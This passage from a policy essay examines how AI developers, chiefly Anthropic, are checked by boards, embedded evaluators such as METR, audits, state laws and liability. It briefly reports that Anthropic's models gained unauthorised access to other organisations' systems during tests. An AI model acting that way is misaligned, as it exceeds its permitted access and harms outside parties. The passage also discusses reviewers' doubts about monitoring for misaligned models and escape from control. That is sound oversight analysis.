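Many of these arrangements are too new to have a track record. Anthropic's founders received their special share only when the company went public. There is no publicly known case of the trust's directors forcing management to delay a model, or of OpenAI's safety committee using its power to halt one. Aprill warns that companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed, so either body may have influenced a decision in private. But the lack of public conflict so far is weak reassurance, because Ben & Jerry's also went 20 years without one.

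The clearest test came in 2023, when OpenAI's old board lost to investors and staff despite its legal powers. The conditions of 2025 wouldn't stop investors and staff from making the same threats again. Fried thinks the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than the old board was, which may worry investors, but they are also not much better protected from a revolt.

Anthropic's cash reserves would make it less vulnerable to a loss of funding in such a fight. But it could lose its researchers just as quickly, because the value of their shares might visibly fall if the board delayed a model. They could threaten to resign, as OpenAI's employees did, and the Class E shares also give them a vote on some matters.

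## Can outside checks correct the incentives?

Directors, trustees and staff all work within the company or need the support of its large shareholders. Outsiders who own no shares lose nothing when a release is delayed. If they can verify a developer's claims about its models' abilities and safety, the developer gains less by exaggerating either. A careful developer also loses fewer customers if outsiders can hold its rivals to the same precautions.

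Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend three more months testing a model. If only one tests, it loses $5 billion of business to the other. Each developer's tests also save each company $2 billion in expected losses from a disaster. A developer that tests alone therefore ends up $3 billion worse off, and its rival gains $7 billion. If both test, each gains $4 billion. But whatever its rival does, a developer is $3 billion better off skipping the tests, so both skip them and gain nothing. A rule requiring both to test would leave each $4 billion better off, as long as someone could tell whether they were testing.

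### Who picks the evaluators and who can publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has worked inside several developers. In early 2026 it assessed the risk from AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies removed nothing from the report that was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes the removal.

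In October, Anthropic began giving METR what it called employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

Anthropic chose these evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It also names the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture had announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude. The partnership is probably a small part of Accenture's business, but it still gives Accenture a commercial reason to want Claude to do well.

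METR doesn't accept cash from developers. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, then approved the final version, which appeared in Anthropic's report on the model.

Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responds that a bank can't send away its supervisors, who work for the government, whereas Anthropic can send away its evaluators. METR has about 35 employees to monitor a company with thousands. It accepts free use of developers' models for research, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

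Gyges also traces METR's funding further back. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, had paid for that programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money to reach METR but admits there is no proof. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

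These ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor. They haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public, though they could affect how it interprets ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a more serious weakness, because an evaluator that expects to lose its access over criticism has a reason to withhold some of it.

Publication rights also matter less if the company can remove the evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, particularly for anyone who thinks the race is already too fast, but a company protecting its lead would give the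 same reason. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge whether an evaluator was too friendly. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks most talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute. On that view, evaluators should mainly produce new evidence.

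### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Misaligned models pursue goals their developer didn't intend. The argument rests on eight claims. Anthropic thinks, for example, that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

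METR's reviewers also thought the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

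The difference matters most for the next model. Anthropic's safeguards should give some protection against a more capable successor if they work as well as the company thinks. But if its models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, they lose some of that safety each time Anthropic improves them, as its investors are paying it to do.

The reviewers worked under older terms than those announced in October. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not most of the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. But if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only those it finds acceptable.

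METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field, supported the conclusion.

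On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Three days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that no existing model had crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress. The two statements may refer to different thresholds, but someone deciding whether to buy shares would still have learned more from reading both.

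### When the firm under review pays

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, usually for a fee from that borrower. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged borrowers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did in this period, and that its ratings rose to match after it began charging borrowers in 1974.

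Financial auditors have the same problem, and it gets worse when they sell other services to the firm they audit. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Andersen approved accounts that later turned out to be badly misleading.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants. At about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

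Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. METR already has one of the protections, since developers don't pay it cash. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and nobody sends a second team to repeat their work. Repeating it would also be harder than measuring a chimney a second time, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether a model would try to escape control.

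### What the new rules require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to large frontier developers. The Paypers describes the California and New York requirements listed in the table, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits, and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the federal deadlines.

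| Rule | What developers must do | Are staff who report problems protected? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | Yes, but mainly staff whose job is to manage the gravest risks |
| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Only under New York's general labour law |
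| SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Have an independent audit every year from 2028 | Illinois's general whistleblower law covers reports of serious danger to the public |
| White House Accord, signed in September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | The accord is voluntary, so it gives staff no right to sue |

SB 53 makes it riskier for developers to hide dangers by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also gives some legal protection to the safety staff most likely to know about a problem, though other employees may notice one too. The law has no comparable rule against exaggerating how useful a model is, which remains a matter for securities and consumer law.

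California's SB 53 leaves the pace of release largely to the company, which writes its own framework and could write a weak one. The campaigner Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz summarises, objects that Anthropic created a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. He also said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of the law than California passed.

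New York's 72-hour deadline gives a company less time to keep an incident quiet during a share sale. But the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity or a shareholder lawsuit would probably worry the company more.

The Illinois audits could change more, because auditors, unlike investors, can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. But a yearly audit may come months after a release, when the model has already reached millions of users. The Gujarat experiment also suggests that how well audits work depends heavily on who chooses the auditor.

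The White House Accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, so it binds several of the main American rivals at once, which no single company's promise could do. But minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Companies can also leave the accord, and are most likely to want to when complying becomes expensive.

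### Slowing down together

None of these rules makes developers wait for each other. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. They gave up much less by signing than they would have by resigning, but the letter is consistent with the two-developer example, in which staff at either company could want both companies to test but not want their own to test alone.

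In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would go further. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period would change the incentives most. A developer that waits alone loses two or three months to its rivals. If every American developer has to wait, none falls behind another, and each has less reason to rush its tests. The rule wouldn't cover Chinese developers, so Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. A uniform wait would also help the leading developer keep its lead, which is why opponents call such proposals regulatory capture.

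The proposals are unlikely to become law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks members of the new Congress want heavy regulation. But any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, a constraint Londono welcomes.

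Without legislation, companies could agree among themselves on a slowdown, but competition law makes that risky. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

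The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would reduce competition. A private deal to delay models would carry much more legal risk for the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

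An antitrust exemption would remove this risk, but companies could abuse it by agreeing to limit supply or keep prices high in the name of safety. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it legally safe to share test methods and incident reports. Agreements on release dates, the most valuable kind of coordination, would probably still need a law to protect them.

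### Money in the elections

AI companies, executives and investors have committed large sums to electing the legislators who write their industry's rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national rules over differing state laws, said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February, the *New York Times* reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

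On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. That was a ninth or tenth of the other two sums combined, though the group had other donors. All of these figures are donors' commitments from early in the election year, not what the groups had spent by November.

Leading the Future's early targets included Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. A campaign like that can influence other legislators even if it fails, because they can see that sponsoring such a law might make them targets too.

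The spending suggests that these donors expect regulation to affect their businesses, but it doesn't show which side is right about the rules. Anthropic's donation, only about 0.1% of one quarter's revenue, supports policies that it has publicly favoured for years, but it also helps the company influence the details.

### Would the market do it anyway?

Opponents of regulation can argue that markets already punish careless developers, who lose customers when a model fails, pay more for insurance, and can be sued by victims. Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy relies on similar pressure from recruits and customers. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

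Customers punish failures that cost them money, but a bank has much less reason to switch suppliers over the risk that the supplier's model might help someone attack a hospital. When Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, those organisations weren't the ones deciding whether to buy Claude.

Investors seem to have tolerated that danger. Anthropic described the break-ins and the possibility of a catastrophe in its prospectus, and its shares still rose 17% on the first day. Investors may have already known about the risks and allowed for them in the share price, but that price still leaves out most of the harm to everyone else.

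Insurers could in principle act as private regulators by inspecting developers and charging careless ones more. To set a premium, they need some idea of how often losses occur and how large they could be, but nobody has useful statistics on AI catastrophes. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Excluding a risk may make a developer more careful, since it would have to pay for the damage itself, but insurers then have no reason to inspect the developer.

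Liability works well when a company can afford the damage it causes, but *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why it works poorly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a precaution costs $50 billion and reduces the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It saves society $100 billion on average, twice what it costs. But a company worth $1.75 trillion, Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves its shareholders only $17.5 billion and they would be better off without it.

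Legislators could make developers buy insurance against such a disaster, so that the premium reflected more of the harm. That would help only up to the amount insurers could pay, and Anthropic has warned its investors that the entire industry might be unable to cover one.
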